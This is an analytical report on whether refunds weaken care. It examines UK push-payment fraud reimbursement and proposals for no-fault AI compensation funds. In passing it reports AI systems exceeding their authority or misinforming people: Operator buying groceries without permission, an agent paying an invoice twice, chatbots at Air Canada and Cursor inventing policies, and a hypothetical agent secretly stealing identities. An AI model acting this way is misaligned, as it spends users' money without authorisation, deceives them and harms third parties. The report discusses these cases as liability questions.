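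Murdoch also wanted banks that had fallen short to refund customers who had been careless. He thought it implausible that customers would take less care as a result, because they would still face a stressful dispute and almost two months without their money, and could hardly rely on their bank to make a mistake as well. These arguments are reasonable for the 2018 draft, but he gave no data on how customers behave, and the arguments weaken as refunds become faster and more certain.

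### Where prevention should increase

If care depends on who pays, firms should do more to prevent fraud once they have to refund it. The biggest change should come from firms whose customers lost the most and got the least back. Suppose a monitoring system costs £2 million a year and stops a fifth of a firm's fraud. If the firm's customers lose £40 million a year and it refunds 10% of that, the system saves the firm £800,000 a year, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the firm has to refund everything, the saving rises to £8 million. A firm that had the same losses but already refunded 90% of them would have bought the system anyway. For a firm whose customers lose £5 million a year, the system wouldn't be worth buying even with full refunds.

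Researchers can therefore test the view by ranking firms on the losses they left with customers before the rules changed. A bank such as TSB, which had already guaranteed refunds, should change its behavior less than a bank with similar fraud losses that had refused most claims. If the rules also charge the firms where fraudsters hold accounts, those firms should start screening new accounts and incoming payments more closely.

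Besides improving fraud detection, firms that have to refund victims can reduce their losses by delaying payments, lowering limits or turning away risky customers, which also burdens honest customers. Fraudsters may move to kinds of payment that no firm has to refund, so researchers need to count losses there too. If firms can still refuse refunds to customers who ignore warnings, the number of warnings may rise faster than the amount of fraud they prevent.

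## Proposals for no-fault AI funds and the objection that they weaken deterrence

If care depends on who pays, the most important feature of an AI compensation fund is who finances it. Some published proposals would have AI firms pay, one would have taxpayers pay, and others leave this open. The proposals also differ on which harms to cover and whether victims may still go to court.

### What the proposals would do

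Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, made one of the earliest proposals. They start from the rule that people are generally liable only for harm they could have foreseen, which is hard to apply to some AI failures. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on ten photos of wolves and ten of huskies. Every wolf photo had snow in the background, so the system learned to detect snow and labelled huskies in snow as wolves. If a similarly odd failure harmed someone and nobody could have foreseen it, the victim might have nobody to sue.

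Erdélyi and Erdélyi therefore propose "AI guarantee schemes", similar to those that repay depositors when a bank fails. People could claim if a lawsuit was hopeless, too expensive or too complicated, but would give up the right to sue once they accepted an award. The agency that already regulates each sector would run its scheme. AI firms would have to join and pay in advance, with riskier firms paying more. Taxpayers and users would pay nothing, because the schemes are meant to influence the industry's incentives. They acknowledge that existing no-fault accident insurance promotes carelessness, and that the usual remedies, such as recourse against whoever caused the harm, make compensation slower and more expensive.

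One of their other suggestions could reduce care outside the schemes. Under the Hand Formula, a test from US negligence law, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*. The two authors would add *U*, the economic and social benefit of AI, so that a firm is careless only if

*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*.

Under the usual formula, a firm is careless if it skips a £10,000 test that would have removed an expected loss of £50,000. If a court credits the system with £60,000 of social benefit, skipping the test becomes acceptable, even though the firm could have run it without losing that benefit. Including *U* in the formula makes sense only if *U* counts just the benefits that the precaution would have sacrificed.

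They also describe Tracy Pearl's plan to compensate victims of self-driving car crashes in the United States. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car, and victims could choose between the fund and the courts. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs, so the plan includes some prevention as well as compensation.

Vellinga (2024), in *Rethinking compensation in light of the development of AI*, proposes a narrower fund for the EU. It would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm from systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Claimants wouldn't have to prove a defect, and some relatives could claim after a death. The companies that put these systems on the market would finance the fund, or their distributors would if the companies were outside the EU. Property damage and purely financial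 loss would be left to the courts. Vellinga expects the contributors to respond to the cost because they control the risks, and suggests giving the fund a right of recourse. But Vellinga also calls for economic research into whether the fund would harm prevention.

In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran proposes a publicly funded compensation scheme for harm caused in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which firms test new products under supervision while the regulator relaxes some of the rules. Firms in sandboxes usually remain liable for the harm they cause, while governments either say nothing about their own responsibility or, as in Utah, rule it out. Tran argues that a state that designs an experiment and sets its safety criteria shares responsibility for the results. The scheme would pay victims without proof of fault or defect, alongside strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm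 even if it was careful.

A shorter paper, Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, leaves open whether the scheme should supplement lawsuits or replace them, and doesn't discuss whether it would make firms less careful. In the longer paper, Tran separates deterrence from redress and argues that reducing what firms pay victims need not make them negligent if other forms of liability remain. That condition matters a great deal in a sandbox, where EU authorities can waive fines for participants who follow their guidance. Tran accepts that suspending fines weakens prevention. If the state also paid the victims, strict liability would be one of the few financial reasons left to take care.

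In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives. The "carrot" is immunity from lawsuits in return for audits or disclosure, and the "net" is no-fault compensation, with set payments for categories of harm such as unauthorised transactions or business disruption. Haykel does not list everyone who would pay into the fund, but assumes that developers would. He suggests starting with a pilot, perhaps for AI agents that handle money. He warns that developers may "systematically under-invest" in safety if a collective fund covers the harm, and that if membership is voluntary, the safest firms may leave to avoid subsidising the others.

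Some proposals focus on bodily injury. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that AI systems that advise clinicians add to the existing case for no-fault compensation. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, proposes a programme for patients injured by medical AI, based on the US scheme for vaccine injuries. Sie treats weaker deterrence as an advantage, writing that the people who develop and use these systems "should not be deterred by liability concerns or economic disincentives". Tran argues more mildly that strict liability may deter firms too much if they bear it alone.

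Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a US federal law similar to workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault. Victims of physical harm from certain AI products would receive scheduled benefits and lose the right to sue under state law. Firms would include the cost of this cover in the price of their products. Logue expects this to deter harm better than negligence law does, so supporting a no-fault scheme doesn't have to mean accepting weaker incentives.

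Tran's 2026 paper on cross-border harm discusses the layers of cover for nuclear accidents but offers no specific design for AI. Under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, private insurance provides at least €700 million, national cover at least €500 million more, and cover shared between states at least another €300 million. Tran warns that public money for AI harm could make the public bear the losses while profits stay private. Tran also finds that few scholars want the state to underwrite a whole scheme unless it is deeply involved in the activity, as in a regulatory sandbox.

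Most of these plans would not help the business whose AI agent paid an £8,000 invoice twice. The proposals by Vellinga and Logue cover injuries, and Tran's covers experiments. Under Haykel's pilot, the business would have to argue that a payment was unauthorised even though it had given the agent authority to pay. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's schemes might cover the loss if a lawsuit looked hopeless.

### Why advocates want a fund

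The main argument for a fund is that lawsuits over AI are hard to win. Tran points out that even a system's developers often can't explain how it reached a particular output, so a victim has little chance of showing which mistake caused the harm. There is also the "problem of many hands". Different companies may collect the data, design the model, train it and build it into a product, and the combination may injure someone even if each company did its part properly.

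Haykel adds a problem with American rules on shared blame. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental AI agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, after he had logged it into his online grocery account. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, a claimant who is even 1% to blame recovers nothing. In another 33 states, claimants recover nothing if their share of the blame reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A developer could argue that a user who gave an agent access to payment details was at least half responsible. Hardly anyone would sue over $31, so a developer could make the same small mistake thousands of times without paying damages.

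Courts and tribunals can sometimes handle claims of AI harm without a no-fault fund. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled in his favour. Responsibility was fairly clear because the airline had put the chatbot on its own website. The argument for no-fault funds is much stronger when several firms are involved and no one has a clear record of what happened.

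The vaccine scheme that Tran and Sie want to copy was a compromise. CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* explains that lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the US market, while most people who sued them lost. Congress limited the liability of manufacturers and doctors, and gave claimants an easier route to compensation that doesn't require proof of fault. The scheme was partly meant to reduce legal pressure on producers. That is a good reason when a country might run out of childhood vaccines, but a weaker one for AI, which companies show no sign of abandoning.

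Victims may still have to prove causation under a no-fault fund. The vaccine scheme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time, but other claimants have to prove the link. The opacity of AI systems would make that difficult for victims of AI, so a fund for AI harm would need presumptions too, such as one that the system was responsible when certain things go wrong. Broader presumptions would lead the fund to pay more people harmed by AI, but also more people whose losses had nothing to do with it. Running a fund can also be difficult. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) reports that demands on the two US vaccine programmes, and the difficulties they face, have grown over time.

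### The deterrence objection

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a US law professor, uses driving to explain the purpose of liability. A driver who has to pay for hitting someone has a reason to avoid texting and speeding, and to skip unnecessary trips. Weil wants the companies that build and deploy AI to face the same kind of cost. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes this in economists' terms. Harm to outsiders is a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on other people, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay.

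Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, applies this mainly to bystanders. Users who are badly treated can leave. In April 2025, for example, a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device. Haykel reports that customers cancelled in large numbers, and that the company apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. Bystanders don't have that option. Firms keep the revenue from their systems while outsiders bear some of the harm, so firms spend too little on protecting them. Weil argues that companies that had to pay for the harm would look for the best precautions themselves, including design changes and tests before staff use a system widely within the company.

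Weil was arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the article doesn't discuss compensation funds. But its reasoning also applies to any fund that replaces lawsuits and charges firms the same regardless of what their own systems do.

The article also criticizes ordinary negligence law. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but rarely whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. He therefore prefers strict liability, and helped to design a Rhode Island bill that moves in that direction. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer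 would be liable if the same conduct by a human would have been unlawful, and neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has drafted a model law that would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims could be compensated without proof that the developer was careless. The group's summary of the law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that these companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care. Supporters of the law and advocates of no-fault funds agree that compensation shouldn't depend on proof of carelessness. They differ mainly over whether the responsible firm should pay the compensation itself.

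A hypothetical example illustrates when a fund would weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer could prevent £5 million of harm by spending £1 million on testing. The testing pays for itself only if the developer would otherwise bear more than 20p of every pound of harm. Suppose also that the developer contributes a tenth of an industry fund, and that contributions depend on a firm's size, not on the claims against it.

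| Who pays for the harm | Developer's cost per £1 of harm it causes | Does it pay for the testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, after lawsuits that recover 40p per £1 | 40p | Yes |
| Developer, after lawsuits that recover 5p per £1 | 5p | No |
| State fund, with no lawsuits | 0p | No |
| Industry fund, with no lawsuits | 10p | No |
| Industry fund that recovers 30p per £1 from the developer | 37p | Yes |
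| Developer pays every victim, without proof of fault | £1 | Yes |

The developer's 37p is the 30p that the fund recovers plus a tenth of the remaining 70p. The figures leave out legal costs and bad publicity, but they show that the objection depends on how much lawsuits would have recovered without a fund. An industry fund with flat contributions weakens the developer's incentive to take care if lawsuits would have recovered 40p, but slightly strengthens it if they would have recovered 5p.

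Contributions that rise with a firm's risk could restore some of the incentive, but they would work much like a tax on risk, and LawAI doubts that anyone could set such a tax well. A carbon tax works because the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is roughly known, whereas the effect of one AI lab's decision on overall risk is much harder to measure. Haykel sees a similar obstacle, which is that data on AI failures are scarce and a fund can't estimate the right contributions without them.

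### How a fund could keep deterrence

The fund could pay victims first and recover the money afterwards. Haykel points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when the responsible company can't or won't, and then pursues the company. Victims don't have to wait for a dispute over blame to be settled, although the fund still has to establish who is responsible to recover its money. A fund would also receive many similar claims, so it could notice patterns that a single victim could not. But if nobody can trace a harm to a particular firm, the fund will have no more success in court than the victim would.

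Better records would help a fund recover its money. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using logs of what users and agents did to set insurance premiums, and a fund could use the same logs. However, the firms that write the software also decide what it records, and *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* warns that developers could design the records on which their future liability depends. British banks did something similar when they bought security hardware partly to defeat customers' claims. A fund would probably have to set the record-keeping requirements itself.

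Another option is to allow lawsuits only in the worst cases. Twelve US states have no-fault car insurance, and Haykel notes that such systems still allow people with severe enough injuries to sue. A severity threshold suits car accidents better than software, which can repeat a small error for very many people. If an agent wrongly spent $31 for each of a million users, the total would be $31 million, but no single user would reach the threshold. The fund itself would need to combine such claims and seek the money from the developer.

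Lawmakers could also allow lawsuits only for serious fault. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. If a fund followed the same rule, a developer would pay no more than its contributions for harm caused by ordinary carelessness, which is probably much more common than recklessness.

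Regulators could take over prevention altogether. In theory, a fine equal to the harm would give a firm the same incentive to take care as compensating the victim. Vellinga relies partly on the AI Act's safety requirements to limit risks before anyone claims compensation, and Haykel suggests that developers could earn immunity by accepting audits and joining a fund. Weil doubts this would be enough. Regulators have to decide in advance how dangerous AI is, which experts disagree about, and firms have little reason to do more than the rules require. Under liability, firms instead pay for whatever harm happens, including harm no regulator thought of.

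### Where the two sides disagree

**Victims' care.** Logue believes that consumers largely can't be deterred, because they misjudge risks and their health and disability insurers don't charge them more for using risky AI products. If that is right, compensating them does little to reduce their care. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* gives more weight to the possibility that patients will be careless. When records can't distinguish an AI system's error from a patient's failure to follow treatment, a payment that makes the system's owner careful also protects the patient from losses caused by their own carelessness. Most of the fund proposals discuss developers' care at length and users' care hardly at all. Existing funds do address claimants' care. For example, the international oil pollution fund that Vellinga describes can reduce or refuse payment to claimants who contributed to their own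 loss.

Tran argues that developers often can't predict or control what their systems do once in use. If so, charging them mostly raises costs. Weil, however, thinks developers are best placed to find precautions. Unpredictability doesn't settle the matter, because a firm that can't foresee each failure can still choose how much to test. Nobody could have listed every photo the wolf and husky classifier would get wrong, but testing it on a few photos of wolves on grass would have exposed the problem.

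A fund weakens each firm's incentive to take care more when more firms share its costs. The Future of Life Institute's draft law describes the development of the most powerful models as concentrated in a few companies. A company that paid 40% of a fund's costs would bear 40p of every pound of harm it caused, even with flat contributions. If thousands of small deployers shared a fund on the same terms, each would bear almost none of the cost of the harm it caused. The shared pot that UK banks once used for some fraud refunds, and later abandoned, gives some evidence on how pooling affects incentives.

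A no-fault fund can weaken deterrence only if liability already deters AI firms. Haykel reports that carmakers escaped liability in most lawsuits over automated driving, and that the first US jury verdict against Tesla over a crash involving its Autopilot came only in August 2025. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests that developers worry about being sued, though a firm may want to avoid lawsuits without having changed its behaviour because of them.

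Even supporters of liability think it needs strengthening for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer could raise at most £10 billion, a £100 billion disaster would cost it no more than a £10 billion one. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for extra damages that reflect the uninsurable disasters a developer risked but did not cause. Courts would have to stop requiring malice or recklessness for such awards, which the article admits is a lot to ask.

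## Whether refunds made UK bank customers less careful

UK victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud have claimed refunds under two sets of rules, and the newer rules require less care from customers. If refunds make people less careful, the effect should be strongest where refunds rose most or where a bank promised the most generous refunds.

### The refund rules

Banks that signed the voluntary code of 2019 agreed to refund victims unless an exception applied. They could refuse a customer who had given too little attention to warnings, and customers were expected to take reasonable steps to avoid scams. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the code covered about 90% of relevant payments by 2022. In 2023, banks in the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Large banks outside it refunded 17%, excluding TSB, which had its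 own guarantee.

The reimbursement requirement replaced the code on 7 October 2024.

| | Voluntary code | Reimbursement requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those that signed | All that offer customers accounts on the UK's main bank transfer systems |
| When a firm can refuse a careless customer | The customer ignored warnings or didn't take reasonable steps | The customer broke the standard of caution through gross negligence |
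| Excess | None | Up to £100, if the firm chooses |
| Upper limit | None | £85,000 per claim |
| Who pays | Usually the sending firm | Sending and receiving firms, half each |

The standard of caution requires customers to consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam, report the fraud promptly and within 13 months of the last payment, answer reasonable requests for information, and agree to a police report if the firm asks for one. Only the first requirement applies before the money leaves, so a customer who gets no warning can make no checks of their own and still claim.

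So the excess is the main financial incentive left for customers to make ordinary checks. In the example of the £400 payment to a builder, a £100 excess was enough to make the customer ring first. But firms can waive it. Among firms that gave Frontier Economics data, nine of the ten that had stayed outside the code applied the excess, compared with five of the 11 that Frontier counts as code firms.

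Firms can't apply the excess or the standard of caution to vulnerable customers whose circumstances materially affected their ability to protect themselves. In principle this exemption should reduce care only slightly, since a person who couldn't have spotted the fraud can't respond to an incentive to spot it. In practice the effect depends on which customers firms classify as vulnerable, and one firm put 2% of its claims in that category while another put 38%.

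The upper limit on refunds has affected few claims so far. The regulator had planned to set it at £415,000 but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule began. Only 108 claims that qualified for a refund in the first year exceeded £85,000. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes with genuine sellers over poor goods.

The move from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one changed customers' incentives less than it might seem. Frontier estimates that firms refunded 54% of APP losses before the rule and 65% afterwards. At firms that had followed the code, the share rose from 64% to 73%, so the amount their customers bore of each pound lost fell from 36p to 27p. At the other firms, the share refunded rose from 16% to 35%. Some of these figures include losses outside the rule, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Even so, most customers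 already had a good chance of a refund before October 2024, so the new rule is a fairly weak test of whether refunds make customers less careful. TSB had gone much further than the code more than five years before the rule.

### TSB's refund guarantee

From April 2019 to October 2024, TSB promised to refund customers who were innocent victims of fraud on their accounts. TSB's booklet *Tackling fraud together*, published three years into the guarantee, reports that the bank had refunded 97% of claims. TSB advertised the guarantee heavily, so its customers were more likely to know they were protected than most people are to know about the national rule.

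In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, TSB wrote that the guarantee had neither made customers less careful nor increased fraudulent claims. It had rejected only 1% of claims, all because it found the customer complicit. The bank gave no figures to support its statement about care. Its director of fraud, Paul Davis, later wrote in the booklet that before joining TSB he had worried about customers taking greater risks, but what he saw there changed his mind. TSB was presumably the unnamed UK Finance member that had run a similar refund policy for over three years and saw no moral hazard in it.

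TSB had an interest in reaching that view, because it used the guarantee to attract customers and was lobbying for other banks to refund more. Outsiders can partly check another claim in the booklet. Robin Bulloch, the chief executive, wrote that TSB's fraud claims had risen, like every other bank's, but that its fraud losses were below the industry average.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024) shows the opposite for APP fraud. In 2022 TSB's customers lost £348 of every £1 million they sent, the highest rate among the 14 largest banking groups. In 2023 the rate fell to £266, tied with Metro Bank for the highest. Bulloch may have been counting other kinds of fraud, such as stolen card details, or an earlier period, for which the regulator has no comparable figures by bank.

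A high rate of losses doesn't prove that customers were careless, and the results differ depending on whether scams are measured by number or by value. The figures below come from the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), which covers cases that closed in 2024 and involved scams from before the mandatory rule.

| Bank | Share of losses refunded | Lost per £1 million sent | Scam payments per million payments |
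|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | 85% | £207 | 103 |
| TSB | 80% | £278 | 91 |
| NatWest group | 75% | £86 | 88 |
| Metro Bank | 70% | £377 | 117 |
| AIB | 31% | £14 | 30 |
| Monzo | 25% | £201 | 117 |

TSB ranked second of the 14 by value but seventh by number. The pattern was similar in 2022, when Monzo, Starling, Metro Bank and Santander had the four highest rates by number in City AM's *Here are the top banks most impacted by fraud*. The ranking by number matters because refunds should, in theory, mainly make customers less careful about purchases of a few hundred pounds. Extra scams of that kind would raise the number much more than the value.

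The average scam payment at TSB was about three times the size of the bank's average payment, compared with twice at Nationwide and about the same size at NatWest. These ratios are each bank's scam rate by value divided by its rate by number. Moral hazard could explain TSB's high ratio, since the promise of a full refund may encourage people to risk larger sums. But the ratio also depends on how much customers normally send, and many of the largest scams, such as those by criminals posing as the police, work by frightening or deceiving people who would otherwise be careful.

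Refunds and fraud weren't closely linked at the other banks either. Across all 14 groups in 2023, banks that refunded a larger share of losses tended to have higher fraud rates by value (a correlation of about 0.46), but that result depends on AIB and Danske Bank, two Northern Irish banks that refunded the least and had the least fraud. Among the other 12, the correlation is roughly zero. For example, NatWest refunded 76% of losses and had a low fraud rate, while Monzo refunded 17% and had a high one.

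TSB's own controls may explain part of its poor record. In 2024 its accounts also received £541 of APP fraud for every £1 million paid in, the highest rate of any large banking group. Fraudsters or their helpers hold the accounts that receive this money, so the figure does not depend on how careful TSB's customers were when they made payments.

Outsiders don't have TSB's fraud rate from before April 2019, so they can't tell whether the guarantee raised it. A large increase in everyday scams looks unlikely, because TSB ranked near the middle of the banks by number of scams. But neither the figures nor TSB's assurances can rule out a modest increase.

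### How Frontier Economics evaluated the mandatory rule

The Payment Systems Regulator, which had designed the rule, hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier published its evaluation in July 2026. It obtained monthly figures for April 2023 to September 2025 from 23 payment firms, which together handle about 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the near-instant system that carries most UK transfers. It also interviewed 25 organisations, including 11 payment firms and four consumer groups, and used a survey of 1,509 people that the regulator had commissioned in January 2025.

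For fraud levels, Frontier mainly compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule. It left out the nine months in between because firms had seen the final rules by then and were already preparing. It dated each scam by when the customer paid and included only those that victims reported within a few months, so that victims of recent and older scams had the same time to report them. This leaves out many investment scams, which victims can take 18 months or more to report.

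Frontier had no control group, because every firm came under the rule on the same day and Frontier judged other countries too different to serve as a comparison. It instead set out the steps by which the rule ought to affect fraud, collected evidence on each step and considered what else might explain the results. This method is better for studying firms than customers. A manager can explain why the firm bought a monitoring system, and the invoice is dated, but few people could say why they didn't check a seller's reviews.

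In its summary report, Frontier Economics nevertheless found "no evidence" that the policies had changed how careful people are when they pay. It looked for three signs of carelessness, each of which has weaknesses: a rise in repeat claims, a high rate of claims refused for lack of caution, and interviewees who had seen customers change.

### What customers knew and expected

Only 24% of people in the January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and 51% of those defrauded since it took effect had tried to get their money back. Among those who hadn't tried, 45% didn't realise that recovery was possible or thought the money was gone.

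Low awareness makes a large effect implausible in the first year, but it also makes a small one very hard to detect. If the 24% who knew had been as likely as anyone else to be defrauded, and then became careless enough to suffer 20% more scams, the total would rise by about 5%. Purchase scams at the 14 largest banking groups rose by 32% in 2023 and were 8% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, before the rule existed. A 5% effect would not be noticeable among changes of that size.

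The survey also took place only three months after the rule began, and awareness may have grown since. People can also expect a refund without knowing about the rule. A quarter of those who had never been victims were already confident they would get their money back. Staff at one payment firm told Frontier it was very hard to keep customers alert to the risk of losing money "because in theory they're not going to".

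Past refunds seem to make victims more likely to expect another, which is the first step of the moral-hazard argument. Of the victims whose bank had refunded them, 53% were confident of a future refund, compared with 30% of those who had received nothing. This is the evaluation's best evidence for that step, but it isn't proof, because the refunded victims may bank with more generous firms and know it.

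The argument also requires that these people check less because they feel protected, but being defrauded tends to make people feel less protected. In the same survey, 49% of victims trusted other people less afterwards, 21% felt depressed or anxious, and 18% felt less safe. Only 15% reported no long-term effect. For many people, the harm that a refund cannot repair is evidently large, and according to the theory a refund will barely change their behaviour. These percentages cover all victims, though, and someone who lost £60 on a concert ticket probably recovers sooner than someone who lost their savings to a fake bank official.

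### Refusals and repeat claims

Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value and 4% by number because the customer had not met the standard of caution. The rate has since fallen. Firms refused about 1,700 claims on these grounds in the first three months of 2026, or 2% of claims, down from an average of about 2,200 a quarter, or 3%, over the previous four quarters (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026, dashboard updated 30 July). The regulator sees no indication that people are significantly less cautious.

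But the refusal rate is a poor measure of customers' caution. Firms did not record refusals under this standard before October 2024, so there is no earlier rate for comparison. The rate also varies so much between firms that it must partly reflect their policies. One firm that had been outside the code refused 28% of claims by value on these grounds, while most large firms refused fewer than 1% or none. A former member of the code had never refused a claim this way and blamed the "extremely high threshold" for gross negligence. Falling refusals may mean that customers are taking more care, or that firms have stopped using an exception they find almost unusable.

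Many of the refusals are unrelated to how careful the customer was before paying. At firms that use the exception, the most common reason is that the customer didn't answer requests for information. Such a customer may well be unhelpful or dishonest, but not answering is weak evidence of whether they checked the seller first.

Even if every firm applied the standard perfectly, the refusal rate would not measure the carelessness that UK Finance and others were worried about. A shopper who stops looking up sellers before paying still meets the standard and gets the refund, unless the bank showed a clear warning about that payment. Millions of people could therefore stop checking without any increase in refusals.

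Repeat claims are a more promising sign of whether customers became less careful. The share of claims from customers who had claimed before rose, but the increase started before the rule and Frontier found no acceleration afterwards. Some increase is inevitable, because the longer a bank keeps records, the more of its customers have an earlier claim on file.

This is weak evidence against a strong effect, because Frontier's measure combines customers who got a refund with those the bank refused. It also misses anyone who claimed from one bank and later from another. And a year is a short time for someone to be defrauded, get a refund, grow careless, be defrauded again and report it.

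Most interviewees told Frontier they had seen no clear sign of a change in how careful customers were. Consumer groups, which had campaigned for refunds, said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of widespread moral hazard. Some payment firms, which have to fund the refunds, were sure that customers had lost their reason to be careful, but couldn't prove it.

### The rise in purchase scams

Several of the firms that worried about moral hazard expected it to appear in cheap, frequent purchases, and the theory implies the same. One firm described a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace, who wouldn't check because the bank would refund the money within a day.

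Purchase-scam transactions rose by more than 10% after the rule came in, while losses from romance scams and from criminals impersonating banks or the police fell over roughly the same period. That is roughly what we would expect if refunds made people careless about purchases but no less wary about their savings. Frontier reports the increase in its chapter on fraud levels but doesn't list it among the possible signs of reduced caution, which makes its finding of "no evidence" sound more complete than it is.

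The rise in purchase scams has other good explanations, though, and the growth in payments may be enough by itself. Frontier counted about 39,600 scam payments a month before the rule, or 122 per million payments, and 34,700 a month after it, or 90 per million. Those figures imply that monthly payments on the system grew 19%, from about 325 million to 386 million. If purchases grew at the same rate, a 10% rise in purchase scams would mean each purchase had become slightly safer. Nobody has published the number of genuine purchases by bank transfer, so this is only a rough check.

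Criminals also changed their methods. Firms told Frontier that after they tightened controls on large transfers, fraudsters began asking victims for several smaller payments. Scam claims normally involve 1.7 payments on average, but in July 2025 they involved two, so the number of payments can rise even if the number of victims doesn't. Small one-off payments rarely look suspicious, and one firm described its ability to prevent them as "almost non-existent".

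The best evidence for this explanation is the rise in advance-fee scams, in which victims pay upfront for something that never comes, such as a job. The number of these payments rose to around two and a half times its earlier level. Refunds became only moderately more generous, and most people hadn't heard of the change, so customers' carelessness probably didn't cause such a big increase. If criminals were moving into small scams on that scale, they probably account for some of the extra purchase scams too.

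Reporting may have changed as well. Customers of firms that used to refund 16% of losses had little reason to report a missing parcel before October 2024 and have more reason now. Some may be using the fraud process for ordinary complaints about poor or late goods. For every 100 claims that firms confirm as scams, they reject another seven as disputes with a genuine seller, but it isn't known whether this figure was lower before the rule. Any such complaints that firms wrongly accept as fraud would mostly count as purchase scams.

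More recent figures give slightly more support to the view that customers haven't changed much. On the regulator's dashboard, claims of all kinds rose during the first 13 months of the rule and have been steady since. If customers were becoming less careful as they heard about refunds, claims should have kept rising, unless firms were getting better at prevention at the same rate. There were 6% fewer claims that qualified for a refund in early 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025.

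Many other causes could have produced the increase in purchase scams, so it is weak evidence that refunds made customers careless. For the same reason, Frontier's finding is weak evidence that they didn't. The data make it unlikely that caution collapsed in the first year, but a modest decline among people buying cheap goods from strangers would fit everything Frontier found.

The regulator has yet to publish refund figures for individual firms under the mandatory rule, according to Cavaglieri in *Nationwide refunded 85% of fraud losses*. Outside researchers therefore can't yet check whether purchase scams grew faster at banks that refund more.

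### False claims

The evidence on false claims, or first-party fraud, is a little more worrying. Confirmed cases are rare, and firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number for this reason. But suspected cases at the 18 firms that supplied figures rose from an average of 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 afterwards. Their total value grew much less, from £2.4 million to £2.8 million a quarter, so the average suspected false claim fell from about £1,600 to £1,100.

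All of this rise came from medium and large firms that had stayed outside the code. False claims plausibly became more tempting there, because those firms had previously refused most claims, honest or not. The firms may also have seldom looked closely at claims they were going to refuse anyway, and noticed suspicious ones only once they had to pay. Frontier rightly warns against treating the increase as a market-wide trend.

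Part of the problem is that firms must normally pay within five business days. Staff at one firm told Frontier that this leaves too little time to investigate, so a person making a false claim for the first time would very probably get the money. That firm estimated that its first-party fraud had risen by 10% to 20%. Consumer groups replied that the rules let a firm pause the deadline while it collects information, up to a limit of 35 business days. They argued that firms that don't use the pause may not have strong grounds for suspicion.

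Firms differ widely in how often they reject claims as false, as they do in how often they reject them for lack of caution. Two firms outside the code rejected more than 4% of cases as first-party fraud, while no other firm reached 0.9%. TSB's rate in the early days of its guarantee was 1%, also above today's market average of 0.2%, although TSB had promised to refund nearly everyone and so had little reason to look for excuses to reject claims. The true amount of first-party fraud is at least the number of confirmed cases, but it could exceed the number of suspected cases, because a convincing false claim raises no suspicion.

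## Whether refunds made UK payment firms more careful

If care depends on who pays, UK payment firms should have changed their behaviour more than their customers did. Most customers already had a good chance of a refund, and it rose only slightly, while the way firms divided the cost of refunds changed twice. At first, several firms drew on a shared fund for some refunds. Later, each firm refunded its own customers. Since October 2024, the victim's firm and the fraudster's firm have normally paid half each.

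### The shared pot and its replacement

Under the voluntary code, a firm that fell short of the code's standards paid for the refund. The industry had no lasting agreement on who should pay in "no-blame" cases, where neither the firm nor the customer had done anything wrong. Seven firms (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Metro Bank, Nationwide, RBS and Santander) funded a temporary pot for these refunds.

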